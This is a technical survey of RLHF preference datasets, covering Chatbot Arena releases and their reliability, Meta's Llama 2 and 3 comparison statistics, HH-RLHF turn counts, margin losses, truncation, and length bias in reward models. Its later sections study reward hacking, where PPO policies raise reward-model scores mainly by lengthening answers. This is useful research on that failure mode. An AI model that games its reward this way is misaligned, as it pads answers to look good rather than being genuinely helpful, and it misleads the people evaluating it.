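LMSYS made its first preference release in July 2023. According to its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), the dataset has 33,000 conversations from April to June of that year, with 20 models and more than 13,000 users. Each record includes the full conversations with both models, the vote, an anonymised user ID and a language tag. LMSYS also released 3,300 votes by experts, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 fixed questions. The announcement doesn't give the average number of exchanges or the response length, but a comparison table later that year gave both.

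By January 2024 the platform had data from 50 models, 90,051 users and 149 languages. Responses averaged 269.0 tokens and prompts 94.9, counted with Meta's Llama 2 tokenizer. These averages cover all the data LMSYS had collected by then, which no public release matches exactly.

Chiang and colleagues promised to publish more than 100,000 votes. In 2024 LMSYS released about 55,000 for a prediction contest on the data-science site Kaggle, and a set named arena-human-preference-100k followed. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the platform, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) include an inventory that lists the second set as 100,000 battles with their prompts but gives no figures for its models, exchanges or response length.

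The next large release covers votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025. LMArena (2025) reports 140,000 conversations but does not state the number of models or the average number of exchanges and response length. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the same data, lists 128,287 comparisons and 53 models. Each row includes token counts, so readers can calculate response length from the data.

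| Data | Size | Models | Average exchanges | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 release | 33,000 conversations | 20 | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
| Everything collected to January 2024 | 243,329 conversations | 50 | 1.3 | 269.0 tokens |
| 100K release | 100,000 battles | Not in the inventory | Not in the inventory | Not in the inventory |
| April to July 2025 release | 140,000 conversations, or 128,287 comparisons | 53 | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |

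The protocol changed on 27 May, partway through the 2025 data, when a new interface began letting users continue after a vote. If they do, the site draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen.

After a clear win, this protocol is close to Anthropic's, except that new models take over after each vote, so most models continue a conversation that others began. About 70% of the votes are the first in their session, and the longest session has 118 votes. A session can have more exchanges than votes because users can send several messages before voting.

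LMArena found that all of Google's Gemini models did worse in votes later in a session, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined much less when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. Later votes therefore partly measure how well a model continues from another model's answer, which few chatbots have to do in ordinary use.

Arena has made only a small fraction of its votes public. In June 2026 it reported more than 82 million votes, so the 140K release is less than 0.2% of the total. The company offers selected academic projects further access under agreement. Its Arena Leaderboard Dataset, published in 2026, contains the full history of leaderboard scores but no votes or conversations, so researchers cannot use it to train a reward model.

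### How far the votes can be trusted

Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest topic accounted for only about 1% of the prompts. A model can also learn to predict the votes better than chance. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, on 20,000 votes from single exchanges and tested it on 3,000 others. It agreed with users 85.5% of the time when ties were left out, compared with 50% for guessing, and 56.8% of the time when ties were included, compared with 33%.

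LMSYS's main evidence for the quality of the votes is a comparison with experts. Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge them again without seeing the models' names. The students checked facts with search engines and took three to five minutes per battle. They agreed with the original users 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

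These rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever was judging. Two people who both vote for it about 80% of the time will often agree even if they never read the same answers. The win rates that Chiang and colleagues report make it possible to estimate this effect, if ties are ignored:

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Expert | Agreement with users | Agreement expected from win rates alone |
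|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 | 83.1% | 71% |

In one of the four comparisons, users and the expert agreed no more often than their shared preference for GPT-4-Turbo would predict. In the other three, they agreed 5 to 12 points more often than that. The test is good evidence that the public can tell a strong model from a weak one, which is what a leaderboard depends on. It is weaker evidence that individual votes are reliable, which matters because reward models are trained on those votes.

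The voters are also self-selected. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Singh and colleagues say the voters skew towards software developers, and note that the 33,000 conversations of 2023 include dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. People also repeat prompts. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from 197,217 single-exchange conversations that the platform sent to the AI company Cohere cut the number of prompts by about 20%.

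The user base did broaden in one respect. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Other arenas can reach people this one misses. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), aimed at the general public in France, had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and publishes its data continuously under an open licence.

### Who supplies the answers

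Developers have unequal access to the platform, which affects whose answers appear in the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. They also found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the month before Meta launched Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

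LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' total is close to that, at 38.6%, when it includes the 8.9% they count separately for fully open-source models. LMArena also replied that any developer may test several unreleased models, and that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users.

It estimated that picking the best of 50 variants adds only about 11 points to a score after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. The programmer Willison objected that a shorter reply on social media ignored the incentive such testing creates. For training data, this incentive may matter more than the points. Developers who can test many variants on Arena voters will tend to keep those whose answers the voters like, and such answers then fill later releases.

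Singh and colleagues tested how much access to Arena data helps by fine-tuning one model on three different data mixtures. With no Arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI model had judged the 500 comparisons, so the experiment did not directly measure human votes. The objection is fair and limits what the experiment shows about the leaderboard. But the gain on Arena prompts did not carry over to MMLU, which suggests that the model had learned something particular to the Arena.

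### Style and substance

Critics of public voting also say that users reward answers that look impressive. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, users preferred an answer that invented a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells data from professional annotators, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its figure is hard to reconcile with the experts' 73% to 83% agreement, unless the battles were much closer or Surge counted many ties as errors.

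Better evidence comes from the platform itself, where LMSYS (2024) recalculated the rankings while controlling for answer length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and list items. This changed the order, and on difficult prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B to third.

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the platform said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The platform also released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and tightened its policy.

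LMArena disputes that pleasing voters is a fault. It says that it is good for testing to help models suit the preferences of millions of people, and that statistical controls can separate style from substance. In 2026 it added a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy.

These controls adjust models' scores but not the votes. A reward model trained on the released data is therefore still trained to prefer the longer, better-formatted answer wherever users chose it for its style. Researchers later tested whether reward models can distinguish style from preference, using Arena votes in which the two conflict.

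## 2023: the first side-by-side tables of turns and length

Chatbot Arena's first release did not include average conversation or answer lengths. Two papers from 2023 reported these averages for most of the best-known preference datasets. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compared seven open datasets with the private one Meta collected for its Llama 2 chat models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared three open datasets with a million conversations from LMSYS's website. Only HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between replies at every exchange, appears in both papers, and its turn counts differ between them.

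### Meta's comparison of eight datasets

| Dataset | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per response | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per example | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (private) | 3.9 | 234.1 | 31.4 | 798.5 | 1,418,091 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.0 | 88.4 | 17.7 | 251.5 | 122,387 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.0 | 46.4 | 15.7 | 152.5 | 43,966 |
| StackExchange | 1.0 | 240.2 | 200.1 | 440.2 | 1,038,480 |
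| WebGPT | 1.0 | 188.9 | 48.3 | 237.2 | 13,333 |
| Stanford SHP | 1.0 | 138.8 | 199.5 | 338.3 | 74,882 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 1.0 | 110.3 | 13.0 | 123.3 | 33,139 |
| OpenAI summaries | 1.0 | 35.1 | 336.0 | 371.1 | 176,625 |

A turn in this table is one exchange, since datasets with one question and one answer have 1.0 turns. An example is the context and one of the two responses, which the reward model reads together.

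For the conversation datasets, the prompt column must give the length of a single user message, although the caption says that a prompt includes the previous dialogue. If the column included that dialogue, prompt and response would add up to the whole example, as they do for WebGPT (48.3 + 188.9 = 237.2). For Anthropic Helpful, they add up to only 106.1 of the example's 251.5 tokens, so the remaining tokens must be earlier conversation.

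Subtracting the response length from the example length gives a full context of 163 tokens for Anthropic Helpful, 106 for Anthropic Harmless and 564 for Meta. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to training with open preference data, lists an average "prompt" of 160.4 tokens for HH-RLHF. That figure evidently covers the whole context, so it agrees with Meta's data even though it is nine times the 17.7 in Meta's prompt column.

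Meta's data stands out because it combines long responses with several exchanges. Its responses are slightly shorter than StackExchange answers, but its examples are more than three times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful.

Some of the table's details should be read with caution. Meta's counts often differ from those of the original releases. OpenAI released 19,578 WebGPT comparisons and Stanford about 385,000 SHP pairs, so the averages describe the parts that Meta used. Meta also reports an overall average of 1.6 turns, but weighting the rows by their size gives about 2.5. The synthetic GPT-J data is a poor test of human preference. *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, a reward model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, picked the preferred answer in 99.88% of held-out pairs from this data. Its developers suspected that some surface pattern reveals the chosen answer.

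### The LMSYS tables

Zheng and colleagues published their table in 2023, and Chiang and colleagues updated the Arena figures in January 2024. Both teams counted tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer.

| Dataset | "Conversations" | Turns per sample | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 338,704 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 78.9 |
| OpenAssistant | 66,497 | Not given | 36.9 | 214.2 |
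| Chatbot Arena, first release | 33,000 | 1.2 | 52.3 | 189.5 |
| Chatbot Arena to January 2024 | 243,329 | 1.3 | 94.9 | 269.0 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (no preferences) | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 69.5 | 214.5 |

The Arena's protocol may shorten conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M, in the last row, includes Arena battles but also single-model chats with no vote. It averages 2.0 exchanges, compared with 1.2 in the first Arena release. This is consistent with users stopping once they have seen enough to vote, though people who want a long conversation may also avoid the battle page.

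The average Arena response grew 42% longer between the two versions of the table, and the average prompt 81% longer. The later figures include the earlier data, so the newly added responses averaged more than 269.0 tokens. LMSYS had added many new models between the two versions, and users had changed what they asked, so the averages alone don't show why lengths grew.

OpenAssistant's average of 214.2 tokens is taken across 35 languages. Llama 2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and splits characters outside that vocabulary into bytes, so the same content can take many more tokens in some scripts than in English. OpenAssistant's 66,497 "conversations" include the trees that contain only a first prompt.

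HH-RLHF's responses are short by current standards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a chat model, found them much shorter than those in recent Arena data and HelpSteer3, a newer preference dataset. The developers used HH-RLHF's prompts but not its responses or labels. They generated new responses with their own policy and scored them with an existing reward model.

### One dataset with two turn counts

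The figure of 338,704 conversations for HH-RLHF is a double count. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CLHA*, list the number of pairs in each part of the dataset:

| Part | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, base | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Helpful, base | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Helpful, rejection sampling | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Helpful, online | 22,007 | 1,137 |

These add up to 169,352, exactly half of 338,704. Each pair has two texts, one ending in the chosen response and one in the rejected response, and LMSYS must have counted each text as a conversation. There are fewer than 169,352 actual conversations, because one conversation can supply several pairs.

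Meta's two Anthropic rows, weighted by size, average 77.3 tokens per response, close to the 78.9 that LMSYS reports.

They do not agree on turns, where Meta reports 3.0 and LMSYS 2.3. Meta's own token counts offer a rough check. If all exchanges in a conversation are about equally long, dividing the tokens per example by the tokens in one prompt and one response gives the number of exchanges per example:

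| Data | Turns reported by Meta | Exchanges calculated from Meta's token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Meta | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The calculated figures for Anthropic's data are close to LMSYS's 2.3, and *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) also supports that lower number. The paper, which presents a method for training policies on whole conversations, breaks HH-RLHF down by number of exchanges. After it removes examples with very long messages, 31.4% of those remaining have one exchange, 28.7% have two, 25.0% three, 12.7% four and 2.2% five, for an average of 2.26.

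The same percentages may explain Meta's figure of 3.0. If workers judged every exchange, each conversation produced exactly one pair that ends at the first exchange. Such pairs make up 31.4% of the total, so there are 31.4 conversations for every 100 pairs, and the average conversation had about 3.2 exchanges (100 / 31.4). Meta's column is headed "per dialogue" and LMSYS's "per sample", so Meta may have averaged over conversations and LMSYS over pairs. In that case, both figures are right.

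This inference from arithmetic assumes that Meta grouped Anthropic's pairs back into conversations, and it ignores the pairs that Anthropic discarded because the preference was weak. But it also explains the gap between 3.9 and 3.0 in Meta's own data, where Meta would have known which pairs belonged together. If the inference is correct, HH-RLHF has somewhat more than 50,000 conversations, less than a sixth of the number in the LMSYS table.

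Reward models are trained on pairs, so the average over pairs is more relevant for them. By that average, HH-RLHF and Meta's data differ by about 0.7 exchanges rather than 0.9.

### How Meta collected its comparisons

Meta released its models but not its preference data, though Touvron and colleagues describe in some detail how Meta collected it. Each annotator wrote a prompt and saw two responses, generated by different versions of the model with varying randomness settings. The annotator had to choose one and rate it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Meta compared only two responses at a time mainly to maximize the variety of prompts.

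Meta had annotators work on helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines, and asked them to write adversarial prompts for safety. They also marked which responses were safe. Only the preferred response was safe in 18% of the safety pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was safe in 35%. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer response.

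The data arrived in 14 weekly batches, and Meta kept retraining its chat models and reward models on the data collected so far. It used the latest chat models to write responses for new comparisons. An improved chat model writes different responses, and a reward model that hasn't been trained on similar ones can quickly become less accurate. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still lists the need for such on-policy data as one of two main challenges with preference data, along with the cost and complexity of collecting it.

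Four of the batches show how the data changed:

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547.1 | 159.3 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 603.9 | 163.1 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 674.9 | 214.8 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008.0 | 258.9 |

Touvron and colleagues say they deliberately collected more multi-turn samples over time and that this made examples longer. Their explanation fits the second half of the project, when turns rose from 3.6 to 4.3. But over the whole project, turns hardly changed while responses grew by 63%, so longer responses account for most of the growth in example length between the first batch and the last.

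Later batches differ from earlier ones in more than response length. Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and the annotators became more practised. As the models improved, it became harder to choose between two good responses, and the share of "negligibly better" labels rose sharply.

### Preference strength and the margin loss

Anthropic had used preference strength only to filter its data. Meta built it into the loss by adding a margin m, which depends on the label:

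loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) − m)

Meta tested a small and a large set of margins:

| Label | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 |

If the chosen response in a pair scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one, the loss without a margin is 0.37. With the large margins, it is 0.80 if the label is "slightly better" and 2.31 if it is "significantly better". The margins therefore train the reward model to separate clearly different responses by more than nearly equal ones. But a difference in scores no longer equals the log odds of a preference, as it does under the plain Bradley-Terry model.

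The margins improved overall accuracy only slightly. On Meta's helpfulness test set, average accuracy rose from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. On "significantly better" pairs, it rose from 79.1% to 80.4% and 80.7% respectively. The large margins slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs, from 54.5% to 54.3%. They also pushed scores towards two extremes, which worried Touvron and colleagues because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how scores are distributed.

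Preference strength matters far more for measuring a reward model than the margin does for training one. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and tested both on pairs it had held out from each batch:

| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model on safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
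| Helpfulness model on safety pairs | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model on helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

The safety model is almost always right when the annotator saw a large difference between the responses and barely better than chance when the annotator saw almost none. Its average of 64.5% is lower than its accuracy on "slightly better" pairs, so the test set must contain many near-ties. With the same annotators and reward model, the average could be 60% or 80% depending on the mix of labels. Meta considered accuracy on the clearer pairs most important for improving its chat models. People also agreed with each other more often on those pairs, so some of the model's errors on close pairs reflect labels that another annotator would have reversed.

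### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Touvron and colleagues also tested two public reward models and GPT-4, which they simply asked to pick the better answer. One public model was OpenAssistant's. The other was SteamSHP-XL, which Stanford had trained on SHP and HH-RLHF. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each one ordered correctly:

| Test set | OpenAssistant | SteamSHP-XL | GPT-4 | Meta safety | Meta helpfulness |
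|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Helpful | 53.8 | 52.8 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Meta Safety | 53.4 | 43.8 | 58.1 | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.7 | 66.8 | Not tested | 55.4 | 72.0 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 68.4 | 34.2 | Not tested | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| OpenAI summaries | 71.7 | 54.7 | Not tested | 71.7 | 75.5 |
| Stanford SHP | 55.0 | 75.7 | Not tested | 65.2 | 80.0 |

OpenAssistant's model is the most useful case because its training data is public: HH-RLHF, WebGPT, OpenAI's summaries and the synthetic data. OpenAssistant measured its accuracy at 69.25% on Anthropic's data and 71.47% on the summaries, close to Meta's results for the same datasets. An earlier version reached only 55.62% on Anthropic's data, so Meta probably tested the newer one. On Meta Helpful, the model was correct only 53.8% of the time, not much better than guessing.

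Some of this drop reflects harder test pairs, because Meta's own helpfulness model also did worse on Meta Helpful than on Anthropic Helpful. It is fairer to compare how far each model scored above the 50% expected by chance. On Anthropic Helpful, OpenAssistant's model scored 17.7 points above chance and Meta's scored 22.0, so OpenAssistant's margin was about 80% of Meta's. On Meta Helpful, the margins were 3.8 and 13.2 points, or about 29%, and harder pairs alone do not explain that decline.

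A reward model can evidently fail on a new dataset even without the longer conversations and responses found in Meta's data. OpenAssistant's model did almost as badly on SHP, with 55.0%. SHP has only one exchange per example, and its responses are shorter on average than those in WebGPT, on which the model had trained. SHP does differ in the source of its preferences, which are votes on human-written comments.

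Meta's safety model is a second counterexample. It came from the same collection effort and was trained on some helpfulness data, but its accuracy on Meta Helpful was only 56.2%. The criterion the annotators used mattered a great deal here, and it probably also mattered for SteamSHP-XL's 34.2% on Anthropic Harmless. That accuracy is well below chance, which suggests that the model scored the more detailed reply higher even when the detail was harmful.

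The comparison with Meta's own reward models has other problems. These models are much larger than OpenAssistant's and trained on responses from the same line of chat models that wrote the test responses. They also trained on several of the open datasets, so their good results on those datasets do not show that a reward model trained only on Meta's data would transfer well. Meta's data also differed from the open data in annotators, guidelines, prompts, responses, response length and number of exchanges, so an experiment would need to hold the other factors constant to isolate the effect of turns. The closest available test is Anthropic's finding that accuracy within HH-RLHF hardly changed after the first exchange, which gives no reason to think that turn count was the main cause of the difference in results.

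Meta first used the open datasets while its own annotators were getting started. It saw no harm from mixing them in, and kept them because they might help the reward model generalise. Meta trained its final helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness data and an equal amount sampled from its safety data and the open datasets.

### Longer prompts and responses for Llama 3

Meta published the same kind of statistics for Llama 3 in 2024. Annotators again compared responses from two different models at every turn, and Meta split each conversation into one example per turn.

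| Data for Llama 3 | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per response | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per example | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 4.1 | 271.2 | 36.4 | 1,000.4 | 81.99% |
| Coding | 3.2 | 462.9 | 113.8 | 1,621.0 | 6.93% |
| Reasoning and tools | 1.6 | 129.9 | 46.6 | 707.7 | 5.89% |
| Multilingual | 1.8 | 420.9 | 77.1 | 1,299.4 | 5.19% |
| All | 3.8 | 284.0 | 44.5 | 1,041.6 | 100% |

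Prompts in the Llama 3 preference data were 42% longer than in the Llama 2 data and responses were 21% longer, while average turns fell slightly from 3.9 to 3.8. Meta took the increase in length as a sign that it was training on more complex tasks. The breakdown only partly supports this, because response length depends heavily on the kind of task. Coding responses averaged 462.9 tokens, but responses about reasoning and tools averaged 129.9, and few people would call those tasks simple.

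The breakdown also shows a limit of calculating exchanges from token counts. For general English, the calculation gives 3.3, below the reported 4.1, as with the Llama 2 data. For reasoning and tools, it gives 4.0, far above the reported 1.6. The reasoning and tools examples may contain text that is neither a user message nor a final response, such as tool output.

The protocol changed in two ways that affect what a reward model learns. Annotators could now improve the response they had chosen by editing it or telling the model what to fix, so some prompts had three ranked responses, with the edited one first. Meta also trained only on pairs labeled "significantly better" or "better". It dropped the margin because the benefit had shrunk as the data grew.

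### When an example is too long for the reward model

A reward model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and researchers often set the maximum below that to save memory. Longer examples have to be truncated, and where they are cut determines which text the model scores.

In the invented basil conversation, the fourth pair has a context of 370 tokens and two responses of 110 tokens each. If the limit is 200 tokens and the software keeps the first 200, it removes both responses. The two inputs are then identical and get the same score, so the reward model learns nothing from the pair. If the software keeps the last 200, each input contains the whole response and the last 90 tokens of context. Those 90 tokens cover the request for a care schedule, the previous reply and half of the message about the missing drainage hole. The reward model may then lack the context that explains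 why a schedule with less water is better.

SteamSHP-XL has a limit of 512 tokens, well below the average of 798.5 per example in Meta's Llama 2 data. GitCode's *SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl*, a Chinese version of the model's documentation, advises users to shorten the context as much as possible and leave the responses intact. This is sensible for forum questions, where the response usually holds most of the relevant information, but riskier for long conversations, where an early message may determine which response is better.

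Truncation can also make a published accuracy look more general than it is. According to ATYUN's *SteamSHP flan t5 xl*, another copy of the documentation, Stanford's average of 72.8% covers only the 18,621 of 20,753 test examples that could be cut to 500 tokens, so it doesn't measure accuracy on the longest tenth. Meta's Llama 2 models could accept 4,096 tokens, enough for the average example even in Meta's last batch.

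*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses a much tighter limit, keeping only the last 300 characters of each HH-RLHF text. At roughly four characters per token, an average response of 78.9 tokens fills that space, leaving little or none of the preceding conversation. If one response in a pair is shorter, its text retains more of the context, which then no longer cancels in the loss.

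Researchers can instead drop long examples. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) removes HH-RLHF samples of more than 512 tokens, leaving 35,908 harmlessness and 34,873 helpfulness pairs. If it started from the base parts of the dataset, this removed about 16% of the harmlessness pairs and 20% of the helpfulness pairs. Every remaining pair is complete, but the selection is no longer representative, because context grows with each exchange and a limit on total length removes later exchanges more often than early ones. *Regressing the Relative Future* limits individual messages instead, to 128 tokens for a prompt and 512 for a response, and keeps about 97% of the dataset.

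## 2023 to 2024: response length found to drive reward models

A reward model learns about length only from the difference in length between the two responses in each pair, so its training depends on how often judges prefer the longer one. The average response lengths that Meta and LMSYS published therefore do not show whether a reward model will favour long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the preference for longer answers in three public datasets. It was weak in the labels but strong in the scores of reward models trained on them, and policies trained on those scores improved largely by writing longer answers.

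### From length gap to length bias

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a quality term and a length term:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c × length(y)

Here c is the number of points that the model adds for each token. With g for the length of the chosen response minus the length of the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

loss = −log σ(q_chosen − q_rejected + c × g)

Take a dataset in which the two responses always differ by 100 tokens and the longer one wins 55.7% of the time. Assume that the network cannot yet tell good answers from bad ones, so the quality terms cancel. With c at zero, every pair has a loss of 0.693. Raising c lowers the loss on the 55.7% of pairs that the longer response won and raises it on the other 44.3%. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share:

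σ(100c) = 0.557, so c = 0.0023

The average loss is then 0.687, an improvement of less than 1%. Yet the scores correlate perfectly with length because the network has nothing else to base them on, even though length predicts the labels only slightly better than a coin toss. If the quality term already explained the judges' choices, including the cases where a longer answer won because it was better, training would not raise c. Length bias therefore depends both on how well the network learns quality and on how often longer answers win.

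A policy can exploit even a small c. If c is 0.0023 points per token, an answer that grows from 100 to 230 tokens gains 0.3 points, whatever the extra tokens contain.

High average length has no such effect, because adding the same number of tokens to both responses leaves g unchanged. When training starts, c is zero and the pressure on it is proportional to the average of g, which is 11.4 tokens in this example. If longer and shorter responses won equally often at every gap size, that average would be zero, whether the responses had 50 tokens or 5,000.

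### Three datasets and their reward models

A dataset's length-rule accuracy is the share of pairs in which the longer response is preferred, which is the accuracy of always picking the longer response. Singhal and colleagues calculated it for WebGPT, 100,000 StackExchange pairs and RLCD, a synthetic dataset based on prompts from HH-RLHF. In RLCD, a language model writes both responses under different instructions. For example, one prompt may include a request for unhelpful output. The instructions determine the label, so nobody compares the responses.

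The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to train a policy with PPO. All the models started from versions of Meta's Llama-7B.

| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Paid judges | Votes | Synthetic |
| Average response length (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Length-rule accuracy | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
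| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Policy's response length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Policy's response length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

RLCD has by far the shortest responses and the highest length-rule accuracy, which is consistent with the derivation. On all three datasets, the length rule's accuracy exceeds chance by roughly half as much as the trained reward model's does.

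Each correlation is calculated across eight answers to the same prompt, so it does not arise merely because some questions need longer answers. The correlation is highest for WebGPT, which has the lowest length-rule accuracy. WebGPT's reward model was also the least accurate. This would fit the explanation that a reward model relies more on length when it learns little about quality, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

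The direction of the length bias depends on what the judges were asked to reward. When they are asked to reward harmlessness, the best reply is often a short refusal. The scores of a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers.

### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues then measured how much of each policy's gain in score came from longer answers. They grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token buckets. Answers in the same bucket are about equally long, so a higher score after PPO within a bucket must come from something other than length.

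Suppose answers of 100 to 119 tokens score −0.4 on average both before and after training, and answers of 220 to 239 tokens score 0.3 both times. If PPO moves the policy's answers from the shorter range to the longer one, the average score rises by 0.7, but none of that gain is independent of length. On real data, the researchers averaged the gains within each length range, weighted by the number of answers, and divided the result by the total gain. Only 2% of the gain was independent of length on WebGPT, compared with 53% on StackExchange and 27% on RLCD.

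The WebGPT figure is based on little data, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets contained answers from both before and after training. The researchers therefore repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average at 120 tokens. Improvement independent of length then made up 15% of the gain, still a small share. The higher share on StackExchange may partly reflect the 256-token limit, since answers there already averaged 203 tokens before PPO.

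In another experiment, the researchers replaced the learned reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for StackExchange and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often judges preferred each policy's answers to those of the policy before PPO, with average length in tokens in brackets:

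| Method | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, without PPO | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. With 500 test prompts each, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

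The judges were OpenAI language models, set up with *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human judges. In AlpacaFarm's own tests, the simulated judges preferred the longer answer 64% of the time, and human judges did so 62% of the time. Some of the success of both kinds of PPO may therefore come from the simulated judges' preference for longer answers.

That taste does not explain why, on WebGPT and RLCD, the last two methods produced longer answers than the length formula with a KL penalty but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing things more fully. If so, the formula improved the answers indirectly. The comparison still shows that a reward model trained on thousands of preferences can fail to give a policy any measurable advantage over a formula that only counts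 tokens.

The researchers tried to keep PPO from lengthening answers by using a stronger KL penalty, rescaling rewards, penalizing length, and leaving long answers out of training. These changes often made answers shorter than ordinary PPO did, but the answers were still longer than before PPO. The two most direct measures, penalizing length and leaving out long answers, often stopped the reward from rising at all. DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets. These results suggested that the cause was the preference data and what models learn from it.

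### The first attempts at length balancing

If the length gap predicts the label, an obvious remedy is to remove pairs until it no longer does. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the size of the gap, in steps of 10 tokens. If more pairs had a chosen response 20 tokens longer than the rejected one than 20 tokens shorter, they discarded some of the first kind until the numbers matched. They then trained new reward models on the balanced data:

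| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before balancing | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length before | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length after | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

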